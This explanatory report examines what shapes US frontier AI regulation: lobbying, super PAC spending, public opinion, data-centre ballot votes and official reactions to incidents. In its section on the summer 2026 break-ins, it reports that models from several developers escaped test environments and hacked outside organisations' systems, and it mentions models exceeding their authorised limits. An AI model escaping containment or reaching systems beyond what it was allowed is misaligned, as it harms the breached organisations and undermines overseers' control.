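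Interest groups can also lobby after the comment period closes, while the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that rules were more likely to change when groups lobbied on them. This was also true when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. That comparison is weak because public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases (The Regulatory Review, *OIRA’s Impact on Rulemaking*, 2020).

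Lobbyists may also target rules that the White House already plans to change. Haeder and Yackee think this is less likely because the review comes late, after the president's staff have had other chances to shape the rule. A Commerce Department rule under the FRONTIER Act would probably go through the same review, so a count of public comments would miss some of the lobbying most likely to matter.

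### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Presidents of both parties have promised to use good evidence. In a 2021 memorandum, the Biden administration told agencies to follow "the best available science and data". The Trump administration withdrew that memorandum and issued its own order on "gold standard science" in 2025. The dispute in AI policy is over what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete.

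The best argument for requiring evidence first is that a badly targeted rule can do harm and be hard to remove. It may impose costs on useful products while missing the real danger, and it may discredit later rules. Definitions in this field also go out of date quickly, as the training-compute thresholds have. Courts may strike down an agency rule that rests on weak reasoning, so waiting for better evidence can produce stronger regulation.

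Few researchers on this side argue for waiting. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in a 2025 article in *Science* that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Some of the same researchers led California's expert report on frontier AI. No single body can say what AI experts agree on, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that the field's leading research conference fill that role. A consensus would give legislators of both parties a common source, but reaching one can take years, and developers release new models every few months.

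In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that evidence is irreplaceable, but that setting too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect certain risks. Such a standard can also serve as a delaying tactic. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s both called for more evidence, which helped postpone regulation.

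The standard of proof can decide whether a government adopts a rule. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. At a 30% risk, the expected loss is $15 billion, but a government that waited for proof that the disaster was more likely than not would still reject the rule. If the risk were only 0.1%, or if the rule would not work, it would not be worth its cost.

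The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence, since the US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. But AI developers hold much of the relevant evidence, including test results for models they have not released. Outsiders may never see it unless a law requires disclosure, so a government that waits for more evidence may learn very little.

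The two sides of the debate over regulating frontier AI agree more about rules that produce evidence than about rules that restrict models. Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They propose 15 goals, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues also favour legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

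| Rule | What officials could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Which powerful models exist and who built them | Reveals little about how dangerous a model is |
| Incident reports | How models fail in use, and how often | The developer judges first whether an event qualifies |
| Independent audits | Whether a developer follows its own safety framework | The developer may choose and pay the auditor |
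| Protection for outside researchers | Flaws that the developer missed or kept quiet | Researchers can usually test only released models |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Risks known only inside the company | Depends on an employee coming forward |

Developers can object that even these rules cost money, may expose security weaknesses and could be a first step towards stricter regulation. The last objection is partly right, since some supporters hope the evidence will justify stronger rules. The evidence could also show that a risk is smaller than critics feared, which would help developers argue for lighter rules. A law could make that outcome more credible by setting a date for legislators to review the evidence and tighten or repeal the rules. Casper and colleagues conclude that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States all have substantial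 room to adopt more rules of this kind.

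## Lobbying and election spending

Hearings and written comments leave a public record, but companies also try to influence policy through private meetings, jobs, research grants and campaign money. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, maps these channels for US policy on general-purpose AI. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, then looked for supporting examples in news reports and academic research. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so their results describe how outsiders see the industry.

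### Which outcomes count as capture

Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if industry influence caused it and it goes against the public interest, so a law that companies asked for does not qualify if it serves the public.

One interview study groups the harmful outcomes of industry influence into three kinds. A policy may be too weak, exempt particular companies, or move duties from developers to the businesses that use their models. Officials may enforce a good rule unevenly or hardly at all. The structure of the regulator may also favour the industry, though no interviewee thought companies were pursuing this at the time.

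Most of the experts worried about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules to affect competition, the motive central to Stigler's theory. Two of the three doubted that this motive applied to AI. One of them reasoned that billion-dollar training runs already keep most rivals out.

The public-interest part of the definition of capture is hard to apply because the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation and legal certainty. Someone who puts safety first could see a light rule as capture, while someone who puts innovation first could see it as good policy. Most interviewees were worried about industry's influence but did not think industry had already captured US policy.

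### How companies reach policymakers

The table lists nine channels and the number of interviews in which experts considered each one important.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists meet officials, host dinners and hold briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers or supply the computing power they need | 10 |
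| Information management | Companies withhold important facts and publicise favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to well-known executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies pay for sponsored articles and events, or befriend journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies and investors give campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
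| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay formal work, such as the writing of technical standards | 1 |

Five other channels of influence came up in three to six interviews each. One is the "revolving door", the movement of people between government and industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from parts of the EU's AI Act. Lobbyists also use personal relationships and appeal to officials from their own party. Companies can influence the private auditors and standards bodies that check their work, and they can advertise to the public. One trade association spent $25 million on a campaign about good uses of AI.

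Agenda-setting can work without anyone asking for a particular vote. Companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, an argument Leach also found in the Senate hearings. They also published voluntary safety policies, which some experts thought would become the starting point for regulation. California's later requirement that large developers publish a safety framework resembles those policies. Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation can be beneficial, so a law that copies it is not necessarily the result of regulatory capture.

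The interview counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel, so a rarely mentioned channel could still be powerful. The counts also predate the first large AI super PAC. In early 2024, only four experts considered donations important, although another expected them to become important.

### Expertise and dependence

Officials have good reason to talk to developers, which know how their models work, what their tests have found and what it would cost to meet a requirement. A rule written without that knowledge might be impossible to follow or fail to address the danger. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable for this reason. Some companies also pay for technical staff in congressional offices, and one expert thought they might do so because badly designed regulation is bad for business.

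The opposing argument is that an official who depends on a company for facts cannot easily tell when it is wrong or has left something out. Several experts complained that developers disclosed little about their models and training data. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than their critics. The staffer compared this to disputing a military strategy using the military's own statistics.

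The same staffer noticed that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts may have spotted unworkable ideas, or industry-funded staff may have discouraged workable ones. Only someone who understood the proposals and did not depend on the industry could tell which explanation was right.

Both arguments imply that government needs the knowledge, so the practical dispute is about where to get it. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government and civil society, and research funding from outside industry. One European expert wanted other groups to have a say before officials write a first draft, because that draft largely determines the final law. Limiting moves between government and industry is a harder choice, because it also reduces the supply of officials who know how developers work.

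### What developers spend on lobbying

Companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, found in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* that eight large technology companies disclosed a total of $71 million for 2025. Its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives figures for the second quarter of 2026.

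| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | Not among the eight | $1.97 million |

ByteDance, Snap and X account for the rest of the $71 million. Meta and Alphabet alone spent 60% of it, and OpenAI spent 4%.

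Lobbying spending is growing fastest among the specialised AI developers. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's spending nearly doubled to $2.22 million and Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects the company lobbied on.

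*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta again spent the most on lobbying of any large technology company in the third quarter, at $5.9 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23% more than in the second quarter. POGO puts their third-quarter total at about $7.5 million, which implies about $6.1 million for the second. Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups must count differently, so POGO's growth rate is safer to use than its total.

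These sums cover everything a company lobbies on, which for Meta included a children's online safety bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates AI lobbying separately, at almost $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists in 2025. Neither measure shows what the lobbyists asked for. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and trade associations generally lobby against it.

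The industry's spending was high before two decisions on state AI laws in 2025. The Senate rejected a ban on such laws in July, and President Trump issued an order against them in December. Issue One cites the order in arguing that the 2025 spending "paid off", but total spending cannot explain why the industry lost the first decision and won the second. The disclosures can show which developers have enough staff to follow every bill, but linking money to a decision requires evidence about particular requests.

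### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the AI industry's approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent it against candidates who wanted rules the cryptocurrency industry opposed, and supported allies in both parties.

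Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is the largest AI political network. It wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. It has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and an advocacy group that runs ads for federal rather than state regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that one of its two leaders was also a spokesman for Fairshake and the other ran a conservative consulting firm. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million.

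Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter it. The network consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026 and another $20 million in July. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, though such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

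The networks raised far more than they spent on candidates. CNBC (2026) put their combined fundraising at more than $200 million by early July. Stan, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White, reports that the AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. Some of the remaining money paid for issue advertising, and some is still unspent.

Counting only AI super PACs also leaves out donations from Elon Musk, who owns a large stake in xAI's parent company. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Musk gave more than $400 million in the 2026 elections. That is about five times what all the AI super PACs spent, but Musk has many political interests besides AI, so not all of it can be counted as AI spending.

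Voters can see that a super PAC opposed a candidate, but not always whom it paid to do so. In May, the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter campaign finance rules, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission accusing Think Big and American Mission of paying suppliers through shell companies to hide what they bought (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, puts the payments through new Delaware companies at more than $30 million.

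### The Bores primary

The largest fight took place in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a State Assembly member, had co-written the state's frontier AI law. Leading the Future campaigned against him, and Public First campaigned for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Published spending totals for the race differ. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, about $23 million combined. Sledge's analysis of Federal Election Commission records gives $21.3 million for the two networks. If Stan's figure for Leading the Future is right, Sledge's total implies that Public First spent about $13 million. Earle describes a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic, including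 $3 million that Public First Action gave to another PAC supporting Bores.

Transfers like that may explain part of the gap, because one count might attribute the $3 million to Public First and another to the PAC that received it. The totals may also cover different lists of affiliated groups. Resolving the difference would require matching each payment in the filings. But all three accounts suggest that Bores's supporters spent more than Leading the Future did, so the result was not simply a win for the side with more money.

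Leading the Future helped keep Bores, a prominent advocate of AI rules, out of Congress, but the winner also wanted AI safety rules, so the result was not a clear victory for light regulation. Bores thought the spending had made AI a more prominent issue, according to Bot Mutiny. Public First's organisers said attacks on candidates who favour regulation had helped them raise $20 million in ten days.

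One cannot tell from the race whether either network changed the result, because voters heard from both sides at once and Lasher and Bores differed in other ways. Curi reports that the two networks' television and digital advertisements during the year largely avoided AI. A voter may have rejected Bores because of an advertisement about something else, but other legislators could still conclude that writing an AI bill brings expensive opposition.

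### The general election

The AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but became much more cautious afterwards. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

Sledge and the campaign finance observers interviewed for the article attribute this retreat to public anger about data centres and jobs. Another explanation is that primaries are a better investment. In a safe seat, the winner of the primary almost always enters Congress, and fewer people vote in primaries, so the same advertising budget can have more effect. Both could be true, but the second does not explain why the group left so much money unspent.

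The network's largest expenditure in a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two of its super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". This was 6% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent during the cycle, so the final share spent in contested races was a little higher than Sledge's figure.

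Stan, citing Fortune's count of the closest races, reports that most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the Republicans it backed also did badly, which suggests that a candidate's party mattered more than which network supported them. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping them. Voters in several places also rejected data centres in ballot measures on election day.

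OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The admission was notable given Brockman's donations, but Altman also had reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign. The results support his view if the aim was to elect particular candidates in close races, but they are weaker evidence on whether the money made legislators more cautious.

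Some accounts of the election combine AI and cryptocurrency money, which can be misleading. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side the two industries backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive general election races to be decided, and that nearly three-quarters of the $250 million they spent on the midterms went to competitive races. This does not contradict Sledge, because most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone.

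### Why win rates do not measure influence

Super PACs often publish the share of their candidates who won. Fairshake claimed 86 victories in 93 races in 2026, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted the races slightly differently and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. If Fairshake had lost every competitive race, its win rate would still have been 80%.

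Win rates also count a $100,000 race and a $10 million race equally. On election night, White's *Election results* listed 88 seats where cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had spent money in the primaries. The super PACs had achieved their goal in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of the money had gone to the winning side.

A group can benefit from supporting a candidate who would have won anyway, because the new member may feel grateful, take the group's calls or hope for its help next time. A high win rate therefore does not show that the group's money elected anyone.

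Spending records and win rates can understate a group's influence, because a successful threat may leave no record of spending. Suppose a group has $20 million and warns that it will spend $2 million against any legislator who sponsors a strict AI bill. Of the 30 legislators considering one, 29 drop the idea. The remaining legislator sponsors a bill and wins re-election, even though the group spends $2 million on advertisements opposing them. The group's win rate is zero, but its threat stopped 29 bills.

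There is some evidence that announcements of election spending alone can influence how legislators see AI regulation. In 2023, before most of the money arrived, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would support like-minded candidates and oppose those who threatened America's technological future. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed reported that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. This is one person's account, and it does not show that anyone dropped a bill.

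White argues that much of the cryptocurrency PACs' power in Congress came from legislators' fear of their dominance, and that their losses in 2026 have weakened that power. The AI networks may have the same problem. Leading the Future's main goal, a federal law that overrides state rules, looks no closer, since the frontier AI proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

Researchers could test for deterrence by comparing legislators who held similar views on AI before the Bores primary. If those facing their own primaries became less likely to sponsor AI bills than those who were not, the threat probably had an effect. The comparison would need to account for growing public concern about AI over the same months, which gave legislators a reason to sponsor more bills.

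## Incidents, media coverage and public opinion

Officials also respond to events and to voters' worries. A popular new product, a security breach or a rise in electricity bills can draw officials' attention to AI companies. These causes often overlap, and a law that follows an alarming incident may have passed mainly for other reasons.

### Whether public interest predicts regulation

A 2026 time-series study tested whether public interest and news coverage come before AI regulation. The researcher combined a global database of news articles, Google search data and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. The events on the list rose from an average of 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 1.00 a month afterwards.

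In this kind of study, one series predicts another if it improves on a forecast that uses only the second series' own past. A simple version of the test for searches and regulation is

R_t = a + b × R_(t−1) + c × S_(t−1)

where R_t is the number of regulatory events this month, R_(t−1) is last month's number and S_(t−1) is last month's volume of searches. The researcher estimates a, b and c from the data. If c is reliably different from zero, searches help to predict regulation. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if there were really none, so a small one is evidence of a link.

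| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do searches predict more positive news coverage? | Yes (p = 0.006) |
| Does news coverage predict searches? | No sign of it (p = 0.905) |
| Does the amount of coverage predict regulation, after accounting for searches? | It adds nothing |
| Do searches predict regulation? | Inconclusive |

The researcher could not tell whether public attention leads to regulation or whether laws, news coverage and new capabilities were all rising at the same time.

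A shared trend can make unrelated things look connected. Electric car sales and AI laws have both grown over the past decade, so a year of high car sales tends to come before a year with more AI laws. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing monthly changes instead of totals, but that does not help if a single event affects both things at different speeds. When ChatGPT came out, people could search for it the same day, while officials needed months to write a rule. Searches would then predict regulation even if officials were reacting only to ChatGPT and not to public interest in it.

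The study also had too little data on regulation to detect a modest effect, since its monthly rates imply only about 50 regulatory events in 11 years. Its evidence on searches and news is stronger and suggests that journalists followed the public's interest in AI more than they created it.

In one study, news coverage of AI was most positive when regulation accelerated most sharply. The researcher suggests that regulators may respond to a technology's prominence as well as its dangers, and doubts that companies have used favourable coverage to hold regulation back. But the study counted regulatory events of any kind, so its count would not show whether companies had used good publicity to weaken rules rather than reduce their number.

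Technical progress alone seems to have had little effect on regulation. One researcher knew of no direct regulatory response to two breakthroughs, the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012 and the Go-playing system AlphaGo in 2016. By contrast, EU legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act after ChatGPT became popular. The first draft, from 2021, had no provisions for such models. This change to a bill already under negotiation is better evidence of ChatGPT's influence than a rise in the number of laws would be.

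The same researcher measured how long governments took to introduce binding rules after six AI milestones. China was the fastest, at 8.5 months after ChatGPT and 5.0 months after GPT-4. But both figures match August 2023, when China's rules on generative AI took effect, so one set of rules appears to be counted as two fast responses. Italy used an existing privacy law to act against ChatGPT within about 120 days. A government's speed therefore depends partly on its existing powers, as well as on how much attention it gives the issue.

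### What predicts AI bills

The number of AI bills in the United States rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. Hatz and colleagues report that the number in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, a 440% increase, but only 14 (7%) became law that year. The number of new bills is therefore a better measure of attention to AI than of regulation.

Bill counts can also exaggerate how many legislators reached the same view independently. ACLU and CNTR (2026), a civil liberties group and a research centre at Brown University, analysed 1,804 state and federal bills and found that they often contain language borrowed from one another. If ten states introduce versions of one template, the count rises by ten, even though one group may have written the template. A statistical test that treats these bills as ten independent decisions will overstate the certainty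 of its results.

Comparing states avoids one weakness of the time-series study, because all 50 states experienced ChatGPT's release at the same time. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined how much AI policy states made and how individual legislators voted. They found that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising. Legislators may have had more urgent problems, or feared that new rules would discourage investment.

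Democrats and more liberal legislators were more likely to support bills that protected consumers from AI. A Tech Policy Press analysis of bills from 43 states similarly describes Republicans as preferring minimal regulation and Democrats as favouring safeguards. Its bills came from a keyword search, which can pick up bills in which AI is a minor subject.

A legislature's resources matter too. In an interview with Parinandi in *Making AI policy*, Grossmann describes party alignment and institutional capacity as shaping whether states use AI policy to protect consumers or to promote economic development. *Regulating AI* (2026) lists 31 states with committees to study AI and cites a finding that such states were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have helped, but states that already wanted to regulate AI were probably also more likely to create them.

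These studies help explain why some states act before others. They explain less about why a government focuses on one developer and not another, because most of the bills concern uses of AI rather than the companies that train the largest models.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

A series of security incidents in 2026 offers a more direct test. Within a few weeks, three frontier developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The disclosures have exact dates, so researchers can compare what officials did before and after.

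| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| July 30 | Anthropic reports that its models entered systems at three organisations |
| August 5 | Meta says one of its models hacked another company |
| August 10 | 51 House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic |
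| September 8 | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic and accuses AI developers of recklessness |
| September 10 | News breaks of Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI |
| October 5 | New York City Council questions four developers |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and notified law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

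That disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company found that three models had reached real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* describes Meta's case as the third of its kind in recent weeks. Google confirmed similar break-ins in September.

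At least some of the increase in disclosed break-ins came from more searching, since Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. The cluster of disclosures therefore does not show that break-ins suddenly became more common.

Officials reacted quickly in public. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported renewed calls for regulation the day after OpenAI's disclosure. A day later, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The House Democrats sent their letters 20 days after the disclosure and called for congressional hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). As members of the minority, they could not schedule hearings themselves, but Hawley, a Republican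 who chaired a Senate subcommittee, could open an investigation.

The effect on legislation is much harder to see. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its committees two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its sponsors had already written an earlier draft. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI safety bills around the start of September. Legislators had introduced both long before the break-ins. Comparing the number of bills before and after July 21 would therefore overstate the incidents' effect by including work that was already under way.

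Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Three other senators, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Neither effort had produced a federal law by early December.

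The break-ins may not have been the main trigger even for these later efforts. According to LaCasse, people familiar with the bipartisan talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the talks. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) also reported that lawmakers appeared to be responding to the resignation. Seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the news of Hawley's investigation, but only two days separated that news from Coxon's announcement.

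Another explanation is the congressional calendar, since members usually spend August away from Washington. OpenAI had also published a technical report on the attack in late August, which gave Hawley new material. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that the senator's letter accused the company of withholding important details and cited the recent warnings from AI researchers. The break-ins may have made officials more receptive to Coxon's warning, which may in turn have given them a reason to return to the break-ins. This would fit the theory that each new dispute about an industry attracts more attention.

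### Which companies drew the attention

Officials treated some developers differently from others. The table compares the House letters with the demands that two senators, Hawley and Chris Van Hollen, made in September. Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have access to information about OpenAI's models.

| Company | How the incident became public | House letter | Senate demands |
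|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The victim reported an attack, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later | Yes | Two |
| Anthropic | The company searched its own records and published what it found | Yes | None |
| Meta | A spokesperson confirmed it | No | None |

The senators may have focused on OpenAI because it seemed more at fault. Its models had broken out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's had reached the internet through a configuration mistake. But OpenAI also makes ChatGPT and was the first to disclose a break-in, so its fame or the order of events could also explain the senators' focus. Coxon had worked at both companies and had just left Anthropic, but the Senate investigation that cited his warning concerned OpenAI.

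Fame less easily explains why the House members wrote to Anthropic and not to Meta, which is much larger and better known. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) dates Meta's confirmation to August 5, five days before the House letters. Anthropic had published its own detailed account, and fuller disclosure may attract more scrutiny. The number of victims could also explain the difference, since Anthropic reported three and Meta one. Or the members may have drafted the letters before Meta's announcement, because collecting 51 signatures takes time.

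Anthropic's answers led to more questions. Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) called both companies' replies "insufficient" because neither had released its logs. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not said how often in the past year its internally deployed models had exceeded their authorised limits. The question is reasonable, but a company that had never looked for such cases would have faced fewer questions.

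A company's incentive to disclose an incident voluntarily depends on how likely the incident is to come out anyway. Suppose that disclosing it costs the company 2 units in legal work and bad publicity, while hiding it costs 10 if someone finds out. The company does better to disclose when the chance of discovery is above 20%, because hiding then costs more than 2 units on average. If voluntary disclosure also brings official demands that raise the cost of disclosing to 4, the threshold rises to 40%.

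OpenAI was likely to be found out because Hugging Face had already detected the attack. An incident that appears only in a company's internal records may stay secret for years, so extra scrutiny of companies that disclose incidents could discourage the reports that officials cannot get elsewhere.

Disclosing too little also drew criticism. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and weeks later Hawley complained about missing information. Anthropic disclosed its own cases and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. A company may accept more scrutiny because it wants officials to trust it, or because it expects rivals to have worse results.

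Officials can make disclosing incidents less damaging to developers by asking every developer the same questions, whether or not it has reported an incident. New York's City Council came closer to this when it questioned Google and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A legal duty to report incidents, such as California's, would also help by making disclosure less voluntary, provided it covers break-ins during testing.

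### Data centres on the ballot

Public anger about AI in 2026 was clearest in local votes on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. On November 3, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

| Type of measure | Number | Did voters approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans | 17 | Yes |
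| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Yes |
| Zoning rules, voter approval requirements and financial guarantees | 5 | Yes |
| Non-binding statements against data centres | 2 | Yes |
| Rezoning and other steps to allow data centres | 6 | No |
| Non-binding statements in favour of data centres | 7 | No |
| Review requirement for large developments in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | No |

The side favouring limits lost only in Harwood. Voters elsewhere had also supported limits in all six votes held earlier in the year.

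The result of 40 out of 41 is striking but less general than it looks. Ohio held 21 of the votes, including four in the city of Wilmington, and nine measures were non-binding. Local measures also tend to appear where a data centre project has already caused a dispute, so the towns that voted are not a random sample of American towns.

The votes are also weak evidence of what the public thinks about frontier AI safety. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes the votes to concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years. Someone can oppose a nearby data centre and have no opinion on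 whether developers should report safety incidents. A developer could satisfy many of these voters by building elsewhere or paying more for electricity, without changing how it tests its models.

### Concern and its weight in elections

A ballot measure covers one issue, so a voter can oppose a data centre without giving up anything else. But in an election for office, a voter who wants stricter AI rules may still choose a candidate who opposes them but agrees with the voter on taxes or immigration. Polls on whether people are worried about AI therefore do not show how many would change their vote over it.

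A minority that cares strongly about an issue can outweigh a majority that cares less. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 voters want stricter AI rules and 300 want lighter ones. If the issue decides the vote of 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, a candidate who supports stricter rules gains 14 votes and loses 30, despite holding the more popular position.

Some politicians believe that AI already matters a lot to voters. LaCasse reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said AI was consistently among the top issues for voters in his district. His account may not reflect wider public opinion, since he was also campaigning for a new House committee on AI and the voters who talk to their representative are seldom typical.

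Chow credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in the November election, but the party gained almost everywhere. By Bonatesta's count two days after the election, Democrats had a net gain of 262 state legislative seats and had increased their numbers in 54 chambers, while Republicans had done so in none. Republicans who supported data centres may therefore have lost because of the national swing rather than that support. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing how far the vote shifted in areas with a proposed data centre and in similar areas without one.

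Politicians may act on their own reading of the ballot results long before anyone completes a study of them. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the vote, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". If those subpoenas also cover model safety, frontier developers will face questions about their models partly because voters were angry about land and electricity.

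## Case histories of bills in California, New York and Congress

Public anger may prompt legislators to introduce AI bills, but a governor or a committee chair can stop them. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier developers, while every comparable bill in Congress has stalled. For each bill, one can ask who could stop it and what changes that person wanted.

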